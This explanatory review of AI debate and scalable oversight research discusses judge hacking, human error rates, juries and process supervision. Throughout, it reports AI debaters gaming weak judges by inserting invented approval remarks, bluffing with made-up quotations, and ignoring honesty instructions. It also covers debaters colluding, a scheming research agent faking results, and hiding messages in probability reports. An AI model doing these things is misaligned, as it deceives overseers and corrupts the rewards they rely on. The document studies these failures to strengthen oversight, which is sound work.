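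One of Alice's late solutions is to a problem about a secretary typing letters. During the day, the boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of the secretary's pile in order, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders could the remaining letters be typed after lunch? Alice assumed that letter 9 always comes first in the afternoon, so the order depends only on which of the first seven letters are left, which gives 2⁷, or 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters are left, there are k + 2 possibilities instead of one, and the total is 704. The real judge accepted Alice's solution, which included made-up remarks in which Bob found no flaws and the judge called the argument simple and correct.

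When Bob took part, this behaviour didn't become established, although Alice still used shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped or failed to justify, which often convinced the judge. He also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, which won him a few votes but seldom a majority.

In one debate, Alice had to minimise an expression. She found a lower limit for one quantity in it and assumed the quantity could reach that limit. Bob objected, in fewer than 100 words, that it couldn't. The judge went through pages of algebra without finding the correct minimum, but it confirmed Bob's point and rejected Alice's answer. In another debate, Alice's solution was right and Bob invented a contradiction in it. The judge checked the algebra and sided with Alice.

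Bob's standard instructions called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded anything. When he was instead told to attack every solution, he ended up behaving the same way, so the reward had overridden the instructions.

The same thing happened when Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give convincing *wrong* answers. At first she complied, and sometimes revealed that she was supposed to be wrong. Training then brought her accuracy back to about the level of the normal runs, with or without Bob, apparently because solving a problem was an easier way to win than defending a false answer. This is encouraging, but a prompt instruction is a mild form of misalignment, and the result may not hold for a model that has learned to deceive.

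Tricks that fool a judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on known answers did much worse on new problems, while the model trained on the judge's votes lost less of its reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one problem to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model that can fool the judge on even a few training problems might learn a habit that it uses everywhere.

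Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions, as in ordinary RLHF, led to faster hacking than having it vote on a single solution. Making Alice write in short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, lowered her peak accuracy and made the later decline worse.

### Why Bob needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. A judge that rejects nearly everything gives right and wrong answers almost the same reward, so Alice would have had little to learn from.

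The main experiment therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized longer ones. All three limits gave similar results. Kenton and colleagues warn that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

The limit applies to honest explanations as much as to padding, and a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. This problem had already come up in OpenAI's physics debates. The limit also addresses only one of the judge's weaknesses. At 150 words, Bob used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the game, though Alice's accuracy remained stable.

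Someone had to notice that the judge favored long critiques and write a rule against them. Developers can spot a critic that wins every debate even if they don't know the correct answers. A critic that wins slightly too often would be much harder to spot, because weak solutions might explain its wins.

In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used known answers to train Bob to classify solutions as right or wrong. He learned to do this reasonably well, so his own ability wasn't the main obstacle. But when they rewarded him for leading the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy or that it changed its verdict too rarely.

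They also tried an even weaker judge, which couldn't reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. Bob responded with bluffs, inventing quotations and claiming that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and brought her accuracy close to its level with the normal judge and no reply. Her replies were poorly argued, relying on capital letters and accusations against Bob. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, they found no benefit from a reply.

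### Critics in other experiments

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time, also with a weaker AI judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and judge hacking got worse.

These two trends are compatible because the proposer can keep learning from the judge's verdicts even after a critic has made them much worse. In the last row of the invented example above, the judge accepts only 15 of 100 answers. But a right answer still has a 20% chance of acceptance, compared with about 3% for a wrong one, so Alice gains by being right.

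The difficulty of the problems probably matters too. The model Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of their problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens. A model that only has to show what it can already do may improve even on a poor training signal. In the Google DeepMind experiment, Alice had to learn to solve problems she had been getting wrong. That experiment also used more capable models and word limits chosen to restrain Bob, so it's hard to say which difference kept the judge reliable.

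*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* studied debate without training the debaters. A proposer gave an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared this with open consultancy, where the proposer faces no critic. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to its performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything.

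| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
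| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The debater's lead over the judge in problem-solving doesn't predict the benefit. The lead was 8.5 points in the first pair, which gained a lot, and 13 in the second, which gained nothing. Debate helped when the critic could classify answers better than the judge could alone and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was only about as good as the judge at classifying answers. Those judges also checked the work far less often after seeing the critic's argument, and they treated the objection as evidence in itself.

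Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model something false, which is worse than withholding a reward for a right one. Almost all the benefit came from the first critique, and further replies added nothing measurable.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The June rewrite of *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added a mathematics task and restated the condition: debate helps when the judge is above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell suspected in 2019 that human judges have such a threshold.

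These critics were useful partly because they were free to agree, so their disagreement gave the judge information. Training can remove this benefit. By the end of his training, Bob objected to nearly everything, so the judge could learn almost nothing from the mere fact of an objection and had to assess each one on its merits.

Results also differ on whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that wasn't trained alongside Alice was no better than no critic. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), researchers at Arcadia Alignment got a different result without training any models. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then favoured the texts that did best with a weaker judge. On programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's verdict alone made them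 more likely to win but less accurate. Adding a critic fixed this. Choosing the strongest critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no further difference.

This may be partly because Arcadia Alignment's method picks the best texts for each question separately, so it can't gradually discover a trick that works on every question, as Alice did with her impersonations. A fixed critic might be good enough against texts picked this way but fail against a model that gradually learns such a trick. The researchers used only 28 questions in their main experiments and say their results don't settle whether stronger critics help.

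### Whose reasoning the judge applies

Unlike the judge model in the 2018 plan, the Google DeepMind judge was not trained on people's verdicts on debates. It learned standards of argument from human-written text and the rest of its training. Kenton and colleagues report no comparison between its decisions and those of people who had read the same debates.

People still wrote the judge's instructions. Under these, Alice wins if her final answer is correct, and the judge should ignore persuasive language, accept well-known facts without proof, and reject a solution that cites an advanced result without proving it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe the human role as designing the debate's rules, auditing the results and improving the protocol. They argue that people can't judge the attempts themselves, because a single attempt at a long task may run to millions of tokens.

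This training therefore draws on human reasoning less directly than the physics debates did, where a person followed the argument and decided who was right. A model can learn its standards from people and still apply them in ways that people wouldn't. For example, few human examiners would give a solution extra marks because it contained praise from an imaginary examiner. People also have loyalties and prejudices that a model may not share, so a training run that is safe with one kind of judge may not be safe with the other.

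Carro and colleagues take the mixed results of their AI judges as a reason to doubt fully automated training, but they did not train the debaters in those experiments. The Google DeepMind result shows that a critic can keep a judge from getting worse over a long training run, which is a different benefit that experiments without training can't detect.

### Tasks without known answers

Judge hacking is visible in mathematics because the right answer doesn't depend on what the judge thinks. Mathematics is also a sensible place to start. Arcadia Alignment's researchers argue that if debate training fails on tasks with checkable answers, it will almost certainly fail on tasks without them.

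Success is harder to carry over to tasks where the judge can't check arguments by calculation. The judge can do the algebra when Bob says that a quantity can't reach its lower limit, but it has no comparable way to check a critic's claim that a research plan is unoriginal. Kenton and colleagues expect AI judges to be much worse at telling flattering or merely plausible arguments from sound ones on such tasks.

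The mathematics task was harder than it needed to be, though, because the verdict depended only on the final answer. A solution with a faulty step can still reach the correct answer, so a judge who agreed that Bob had found a mistake might have to solve the problem to know who had won. If the verdict also depends on the quality of the reasoning, finding the mistake may be enough to decide the winner.

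Researchers also need a way to notice judge hacking when they don't know the answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger AI judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried this without debate, using gpt-oss-120b as its "gold-standard" judge. A model trained against the much smaller Qwen3-4B quickly earned higher rewards from it, but its scores from the stronger judge improved only modestly, which exposed the hacking in this case.

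It may not always do so. Another model in the same study, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, did very well on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares replies to users' requests. It did so partly by redefining the request as a set of specific requirements that its own reply happened to meet, which could make the competing reply look incomplete. If a trick learned from one AI judge works on others, agreement between a weak judge and a strong one is poor evidence of a reply's quality.

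### Use in production

AI companies already have plenty of work that nobody can check against known answers. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work as of August 2026. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the results. Even so, Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no frontier AI company had been documented using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production. Companies don't publish all their training methods, so some may use debate without having said so.

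Debate makes training slower and more complicated, and uses more computing power. If a single network plays both Alice and Bob, what it learns as Bob may interfere with what it learns as Alice. Separate networks would avoid this but need twice the memory.

The method also depends on both players trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that models that were already somewhat misaligned could collude to fool the judge, for instance if Bob chose to overlook Alice's mistakes. They propose starting debate training before a model is misaligned enough to do this, and rewarding the players from the start so that neither gains by colluding.

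## Debate rules for a judge who makes systematic errors

The word limits in Google DeepMind's experiment stopped Bob from exploiting the judge's preference for long texts, but someone had to notice that preference first. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have looked for rules that would protect a debate against judging errors nobody has identified. They began by writing down what debate requires of its human judges.

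They did this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, get back something like a research paper, and then reset the data centre. The danger is that the agent could sabotage the research, for example by faking results. Debate is meant to train it to be honest, and the training continues while the agent is in use. The argument has four parts:

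1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When both debaters play that well, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that fraction small while the agent is in use.
4. An agent that is wrong so rarely can't do unacceptable harm.

The fourth part depends on how low the error rate is. Suppose sabotaging a project requires at least ten bad actions and the agent takes 1,000 actions. An error rate of 0.1% allows about one bad action, while an error rate of 5% allows about 50. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as it could, because a scheming agent might save its bad actions for cases where the judges won't catch them.

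The second part depends on human judgment. To explain why good play should produce right answers, Buhl and colleagues imagine a computation, M, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges decide each line of debate. M would take too much computation to run, but debate is a way to get the answer M would give with much less. If the judges' verdicts are wrong, that answer can be wrong too.

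Random mistakes should average out over training, so the safety case focuses on systematic errors. It needs evidence that people don't make too many of them, and that the model imitating those people doesn't add too many of its own. Researchers could test people in trial debates on mathematics, where the answers are known, but people who judge mathematics well might judge research plans badly. Where nobody knows the answers, researchers can only look for biases they have already heard of, and it isn't clear how many errors would be acceptable. The model that imitates people could also deliberately misreport what they would say, perhaps in collusion with the agent.

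Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure, and they conclude that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques. They suggest, among other things, a rule that lets debaters block questions on which people are probably biased. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author, worked out a version of that rule the same month.

### An allowance for unknown mistakes

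Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, describes the person as a function:

H : X → ΔY

X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers. H(x) is therefore a distribution showing how often people give each answer to question x. M can reduce random errors by asking several people, but when most people are wrong, as in the Linda problem, it has to reach its conclusion through different questions. Irving considers this a demanding requirement for M.

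He proposes the weaker assumption that people are systematically wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ. Nobody needs to know which questions these are. A new rule has to make debate safe whenever this assumption is true.

In Irving's protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob chooses a set of questions to reject, which may make up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the judge answers one of those questions during the debate, Bob can replace the answer with any other. He can use this power to correct the judge's mistakes if he is honest, or to spoil right answers if he is dishonest. If both play perfectly, Alice wins only if her argument survives any replacements Bob could make within that limit.

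For example, there are 11 primes from 0 to 31, but the judge in the earlier prime-counting game thought that 27 was prime, so a false total of 12 won every time. If Bob can reject one of the 32 numbers, ε is about 3%.

| Alice's claim | True? | Bob's best move | Resulting count | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 12 primes | No | Correct the judge on 27 | 11 | Bob |
| Exactly 11 primes | Yes | Leave the judge's mistake alone | 12 | Bob |
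| At most 12 primes | Yes | Declare 4 to be prime | 13 | Bob |
| At most 13 primes | Yes | None, as he can't get past 13 | 13 | Alice |

The false total now loses, but the true one does too, because Alice has to allow for two errors, one by the judge and one by Bob. In general, a true claim is certain to win only if it would survive errors on a fraction 2ε of the questions, so Alice's claim may still be true when she loses.

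The rule protects against people's mistakes by reducing what debate can establish. Like prover-estimator debate, it favours conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of support over long proofs in which every step matters.

The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. With limited computing power, Bob could reject only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently. "Odd multiples of nine" would be easy to describe, but a thousand unrelated questions on which people happen to be wrong might not be. Irving's intuition is that some useful guarantee would still hold under such limits, though he isn't confident.

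### Ordinary questions and the questions debaters ask

The assumption limits people's errors over the distribution μ, so what it guarantees about the judge depends on which distribution μ is. Suppose people misjudge 1% of a million ordinary questions, or 10,000. On a question picked at random, the judge is right 99% of the time. But the debaters choose which part of an argument to pursue, and therefore which question the judge finally sees. If they steer every debate to one of the 10,000 misjudged questions, the judge is wrong every time, even though people still misjudge only 1% of ordinary questions.

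Even partial steering raises the judge's error rate a lot. If a tenth of debates end on the misjudged questions and the rest on ordinary ones, the rate rises from 1% to about 11%. This can happen without anyone planning it, because training rewards a dishonest debater for reaching the questions that people misjudge.

Bob's right to reject questions doesn't solve the problem. If he may reject 1% of ordinary questions, he could reject all 10,000, and an honest Bob would then correct all the judge's mistakes. But Bob would also control every answer in any debate that ended on one of those questions, so an honest Alice couldn't win such a debate either. Questions that nobody ordinarily asks hardly count towards the allowance, so if the debaters ask those, Bob can reject as many as he wants.

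Developers could replace this "natural" distribution with the "induced" one, which consists of the questions that trained debaters actually put to people. Irving points out that developers always know the induced distribution, because they can observe the debaters, but may not know the natural one. Bob could then reject at most 1% of the questions that come up. But people would also have to be right on 99% of those questions, and in the example they are right on none. Testing people on ordinary questions would give little reason to expect them to do better on these. The induced distribution also changes as the debaters learn, so an error rate measured halfway through training may be out of date by the end.

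The newer protocol by Li and colleagues still has this dependence on the judge. For each false claim, it lets Bob efficiently find a flawed subclaim, but a person has to recognise the flaw, and a dishonest Alice can try to place it where people won't notice it.

### Checking what Bob rejects

The debate needs a way to check that Bob stays within his allowance. He can't list all the questions he would reject, because there are far too many. Irving instead adapts cross-examination, which means questioning an earlier copy of a debater.

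1. The debaters receive the question they are to debate.
2. The system saves a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff.
3. The system draws sample questions from μ and asks Cliff which ones to reject, to check that the share is no more than ε.
4. Alice and Bob debate. Whenever a question goes to the person, Cliff decides whether Bob may set the answer.

The system restores Cliff to the same state before every question, so Cliff can't adapt the rejections to how the debate is going. The check is also easy to run, because no person has to answer the sampled questions. If ε is 1% and Cliff rejects 5% of questions, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 50 rejections instead of 10. Detecting a rejection rate of 1.1% would take tens of thousands of samples, but such a small excess matters less.

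Cliff has to know from the start which human mistakes could matter anywhere in the debate, which is difficult. Working this out gradually, as the debate moves from one subclaim to the next, would be easier. But different parts of an argument can depend on the same question, so Bob can't simply divide his allowance among those parts. Irving had no solution to this problem.

### Can anyone measure ε?

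Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could verify ε when many of the questions have no known answers to compare people's answers with.

Irving replied that more resources sometimes produce more accurate answers. Researchers could give some questions to teams with more expertise and time, and see how often ordinary judges disagree with those teams. This requires knowing μ, which he says is hard. The comparison would also miss any mistake that both groups make. If the groups disagree on 3% of questions and share a mistake on another 2%, an estimate of the judges' error rate based on the disagreements would be too low.

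Irving also suggested that developers raise ε until debate stops being useful for the work they need, then lower it slightly. He concedes that this "isn't amazing". It gives as much protection as the work allows, but it doesn't show whether people's actual error rate is lower than ε.

Dai also doubted that many true claims would survive Bob's rejections. He imagined replacing the person with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether any computer program will eventually stop. Alice and Bob debate whether one program stops, but ε applies to questions about all programs. The questions relevant to this program are a tiny share of those, so Bob can reject every one of them, and Alice loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle. Dai wasn't sure how far the analogy applies to people, and Irving's reply dealt only with how to set ε.

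The worry does apply to the example with a million questions. Bob can reject 10,000 of them, so if only 2,000 are about transport, he can dictate every answer about transport. Developers could prevent this by setting a separate limit for each topic, which would allow him only 20 rejections on transport. They would then have to assume that people are right about 99% of transport questions, and good judgment on easier topics would no longer make up for bad judgment on transport.

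Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought that a single error rate was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired or rushed, and those mistakes may be mostly random, but someone who is being manipulated makes mistakes in a predictable direction. Dearnaley wanted a theory of error that accounts for these causes, the judge's skill and the difficulty of the task.

### Juries

Irving's rule changes the debate and leaves the judge as she is. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata considered changing the judge instead in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, they show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce this risk. They also warn that a jury of any size will preserve a bias its members share.

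Some invented numbers illustrate why diversity matters so much. Suppose again that each judge gets 10,000 of a million questions wrong and that a jury decides by majority. The last column assumes that all judges share 1,000 of their mistakes.

| Judges | Questions the jury misjudges if errors are independent | If everybody shares 1,000 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | about 300 | about 1,240 |
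| 7 | probably none | about 1,000 |

Three judges are a big improvement in either case when questions are picked at random, but they are no improvement when debaters can find the remaining 300 questions and steer every debate to them. Seven judges with independent errors would probably leave no questions for debaters to exploit, though seven who share 1,000 errors would still leave many.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata therefore consider it crucial to know how a jury performs in the worst case, across all the claims a debater could present to it. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments measured only average performance.

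How to design such juries is mostly an open question. Voudouris, Witte and Akata ask how to use jurors' confidence, how diverse a jury should be, whether jurors should talk to each other, and whether juries should include AI models. On the last question, Carro and colleagues found that group discussion helped people no more when it included a mix of AI judges than when it included only people.

Adding AI judges might add more shared errors. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studied AI judges who score an answer without knowing the correct one. When checking an answer was harder than producing a plausible one, using bigger or more varied judges did not make their supervision trustworthy. The paper recommends that a judge commit to its own answer before seeing the one it scores, but a judge who can already answer the question has less need for a debate. The experiments also had no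 opposing debater, who might have exposed some of the errors.

### Steering a judge with the truth

A judge who never gives a wrong verdict can still leave a debate with beliefs that a debater chose for her. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies debaters who want to win but also have some other aim. Often any one of several true arguments would be enough to win, so a debater can choose among them to serve that other aim.

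Suppose there are twenty facts in favour of building a tram line in a city, and any five of them are enough to show that the city needs it. Five of the twenty also make a certain construction company look good. A debater that favours the company will use those five. The judge correctly decides for the tram, but also thinks better of the company without having heard any argument against it. Bob has no false statement to attack, and Irving's rule doesn't help because the judge answered every question correctly.

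Holland and colleagues prove that something similar can happen in a version of doubly-efficient debate. At each step of a long computation, Alice reports the probability that the next bit is a 1, and the bit is then drawn using that probability. Bob can challenge a report, but Alice loses only if her figure is off by more than a set tolerance. So she can shift her figures slightly without risking the debate, and she can encode a message in the direction of the shift.

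Suppose the true probability that a bit is 1 is always 50%, but Alice reports 50.5% to hint at one thing and 49.5% to hint at the opposite. From the first 100 bits sampled at her reported probabilities, an observer could guess her message correctly about 54% of the time. After 40,000 bits, the expected number of 1s would be 20,200 for one message and 19,800 for the other, and the guess would be right about 98% of the time. If Alice shifted her figures twice as far, 10,000 bits would be enough for the same accuracy. In the general result, the information also grows in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the shift, until it reveals the whole message.

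Holland and colleagues propose checking for deviations that persist over a run of recent rounds, since a report of 50.5% looks suspicious only when it is repeated many times, such as a thousand in a row. This check gives the judge more work and restricts only messages sent by misstating probabilities. A debater could still send messages by choosing which true facts to give about a tram line. The analysis measures how much a judge could learn about the hidden subject from a debate, whether or not she notices, so it doesn't show how easily real people would be swayed.

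### Other limits on human supervision

An error rate captures only some of the ways people fall short as supervisors. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, May 2026) lists five bottlenecks: people's judgment is biased and depends on context, they hold different and disputed values, they can attend to only so much, their ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise is limited, and they can't verify work that requires expertise they lack.

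Debate was designed mainly for judges who lack expertise, and Irving's rule adds some protection against stable biases. The effects of context are harder to handle because the function H assigns each question one fixed distribution of answers. A judge's answer may depend on what she read just before, and debaters control much of what she reads. Because her attention is limited, her error rate may also depend on how many questions she gets. Someone who is right 99% of the time on ten questions a day may do much worse on a thousand.

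Disputed values raise a different problem, because ε counts wrong answers and people may not agree on which answers are right. Buhl and colleagues avoid this by excluding questions that involve value judgments. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human error, similarly assumes that the quality of an AI system's work is knowable in principle, even if nobody can assess it yet.

In its agenda, UK AISI proposes experiments on several of the remaining assumptions. Researchers could run prover-estimator debate with human participants, which it describes as untested, and test whether cross-examination still helps outside OpenAI's original physics debates. UK AISI also suggests testing stability by making small changes to the inputs to a debate with human judges and measuring how much the outcome changes. It knows of no earlier work on this.

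## Does learning from reasoning settle what feedback means?

In 2019 Shah argued that amplification and debate take the meaning of feedback from people, so nobody has to write a rule for interpreting it. The table compares the seven proposals and groups of experiments on the points relevant to this argument.

| Case | What the person supplies | What gives it meaning | What must be true of human reasoning | Did researchers test people? |
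|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification (2018) | Subquestions, and answers that combine the replies | The combined answer counts as correct by definition | People can split hard questions and ask about everything that matters | No, a program played the person |
| Ought's experiments and OpenAI's book summaries (2018–2021) | Pieces of work, and judgments of single steps or short texts | Ought's rule for combining judgments, or the Boltzmann rule for summaries | People can handle a part without seeing the whole | Yes |
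| Debate as first proposed (2018) | A verdict on who won | The chance of winning is the reward | Lying is harder than refuting a lie | Only informally |
| Debates between people, and later protocols (2019–2026) | A verdict on one small claim | The rules carry this verdict back to the main question | People judge small claims reliably, and arguments survive a few errors | In the physics debates, but not for the later protocols |
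| People judging debates about known answers (2022–2026) | A choice between two answers | Researchers compare the choice with the right answer | Good arguments change people's minds more often than bad ones | Yes |
| Debate training with an AI judge (2026) | The judge's instructions and the rules of the game | The share of the AI judge's votes is the reward | The AI judge has learned sound standards of argument from people | No |
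| Rules against systematic errors (2025–2026) | Answers to the questions that debaters reach | An answer counts unless the opponent uses its allowance to replace it | People are systematically wrong on at most a small share of questions | No |

When a person in an amplification system asks a subquestion, a copy of the model answers it, and nobody has to work out what the subquestion reveals about her values. Debate training, by contrast, needs a rule for turning a judge's verdict into a reward. Shah's argument is therefore much stronger for subquestions than for verdicts.

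### What people already know about each other

Suppose a city council asks an AI system to cut waiting times at a tram stop. A system that pursued the literal request, as the boat pursued its score, could close the stop so that nobody waits there. In amplification, the person could ask what the council wants, and a model trained on people's answers would answer that passengers should reach their destinations sooner. In debate, an opponent could make the same point, and most judges would see it immediately. Both methods treat what the council meant as another question that people can argue about, so nobody needs to choose a β or list the candidate rewards.

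Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule this out. It applies to an observer who sees only what people do, whereas a model trained on human language also learns from how people interpret what others do. A remark like "she missed her stop because she was reading" implies that she wanted to get off there and that missing the stop was a mistake. A model that learns to make such remarks also learns the normative assumptions behind them, even if nobody has ever written those assumptions down. Developers still have to assume that people's interpretations of one another are good enough to rely on, but that is easier to accept than the assumption that all human mistakes are random.

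This part of the argument looks more plausible now than it did in 2019, because language models usually interpret requests correctly without an explicit theory of requests. But developers also train these models on people's comparisons, so they aren't a clean test of the argument.

### A verdict still becomes a reward

The rule that debate training applies to verdicts is very simple. Whatever wins more votes becomes more likely.

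Suppose 60 of 100 judges go by the evidence, and the other 40 side with whoever writes more fluently. An honest debater that writes plainly gets 60 votes against a fluent liar. If the honest debater learns to write just as fluently, those 40 judges split evenly and it gets 80 votes. Its reward rises by a third, though its answers are no more accurate. If 60 judges went by fluency and 40 by the evidence, the fluent liar would beat the plain writer by 60 votes to 40, and training would favour false answers.

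Shah thinks training the people who supply the input is probably worthwhile, and it may well be possible. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) studied whether researchers can get people to express their preferences in the way a learning system assumes. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wenbin Wu, 2026) cites that work as evidence that simple changes in wording or display shift people's preferences. If so, the instructions judges receive could bring them closer to the right criterion or, if written carelessly, push them away from it without anyone noticing.

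Shah's approach moves the decision about what a verdict should mean from a formula to a set of instructions, which can be in ordinary language and which a judge can apply with common sense. That is an improvement, but whoever writes the instructions still has to make that decision, and training will reward behavior that exploits any gap between the instructions and what judges do.

### Grading every step

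A verdict on a whole solution gives little information about which parts were good. In process supervision, people or models grade each step, and a process reward model learns to predict the grades. The first extensive work on this method was in mathematics. Grading each step brings the feedback closer to the reasoning, but a grade is still a label, and researchers use different rules for what it means.

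Suppose a model has to calculate 12 × 15 + 20, which is 200. It makes a mistake in the first step and corrects it in the third. The table shows how three rules would grade its work.

| Step | Is this step right, given the ones before it? | Is the solution free of errors so far? | Can a solver still reach the right answer from here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 15 = 170 | No | No | Yes |
| 170 + 20 = 190 | Yes | No | Yes |
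| 12 × 15 is actually 180, so the total is 200 | Yes | No | Yes |

In *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators marked the first significant error, and every later step counted as incorrect, as in the middle column of grades. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses only the position of the first error, because it may be unclear what "correct" means for later steps.

The last column corresponds to a common way of grading without people. A model continues the solution several times from a given step, and if at least one attempt reaches the right answer, all the steps so far count as correct. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) explains that this method can count a faulty step as correct because a later step corrects the error.

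The grade then depends on how often the solver repairs the mistake. If a weak solver notices the mistake above in 5% of its attempts, at least one of eight attempts will succeed about 34% of the time. For a stronger solver that notices it in 20% of attempts, the figure is about 83%. The stronger solver therefore makes the same wrong step look correct far more often. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) likewise describes these labels as highly sensitive to the model that produces the continuations.

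Human graders also need a rule for judging steps. In *ToolComp* (2025), which tests how well models use software tools, annotators marked a step as correct if it was a reasonable action towards the final answer. Otherwise they rewrote it, and the model continued from the new version. The rewritten step shows directly what to do next, as a person's moves do in amplification. Before the mark can be used this way, someone has to decide whether "reasonable" means logically valid, likely to succeed or what an expert would have tried.

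The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the central challenge for these reward models as getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation. Reducing the annotation needed would help, but it wouldn't settle which of the three columns the labels should follow.

### Explaining and manipulating

A judge can apply the right criterion and still be manipulated into a conclusion. Stuart Armstrong argues in *How much can value learning be disentangled* that telling manipulation from explanation may require already knowing something about human values.

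Almost any AI system has a reason to influence people, because people's actions affect its goals. A friendly system would also care about their state of mind, since it would want them to be happy. An honest adviser who knows much more than her listener has to simplify, leave things out and choose what to stress so that he understands, and a skilled manipulator uses the same methods. Requiring both to tell the truth isn't enough to tell them apart, because someone can mislead a listener just by choosing the order of the facts. Armstrong concludes that the only difference seems to be whether the listener understands the situation better afterward. But understanding is hard to measure, and a system rewarded for improving it is again aiming to produce a particular state of mind.

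Even improving a person's understanding may not be enough. A commenter in the discussion of Armstrong's post gave an example with two options, which could be slot machines. The first pays 1/2 on average and the second pays 2/3, but a player believes they pay 1 and 2. She overestimates both but correctly prefers the second. An adviser then shows her many genuine results from the second machine only, and her estimate for it falls to the correct 2/3. She still believes the first machine pays 1, so she switches to it and earns an average of 1/6 less per play. She makes a worse choice even though the results she saw were genuine and her beliefs became more accurate.

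In a debate, an opponent would have a reason to bring up the first machine's results, because those results would change the verdict. Debate therefore offers some protection against selective facts when the missing facts affect who wins. It offers little protection when the selection changes some other belief. For example, a debater could argue truthfully for a tram line but pick the arguments that also make a construction company look good.

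Another commenter objected that by Armstrong's standard, a teacher who wants her students to understand something is manipulating them. Teachers also seem to measure understanding well enough. The reply was that some religious groups do regard secular schooling as indoctrination, so people have to use some of their values to tell education from manipulation.

Shah could accept all this, since his idea is to borrow people's values instead of defining them. People often recognise manipulation when they see it, and a model could learn to recognise it from them. But the judge in a debate is also the target of any manipulation, and she may miss a trick that she would notice in a transcript of someone else's debate.

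Armstrong doesn't think the situation is hopeless. Developers can ban extreme forms of manipulation even without a sharp boundary, and a system whose values are close to people's has less need to manipulate them.

### What people want and how to approximate it

Armstrong was responding to David Krueger, who had suggested it was reasonable to assume, for the sake of discussion, that someone could specify manipulation adequately. Krueger replied that the post showed only that naive attempts to specify it fail. It would be much harder to show that no specification exists.

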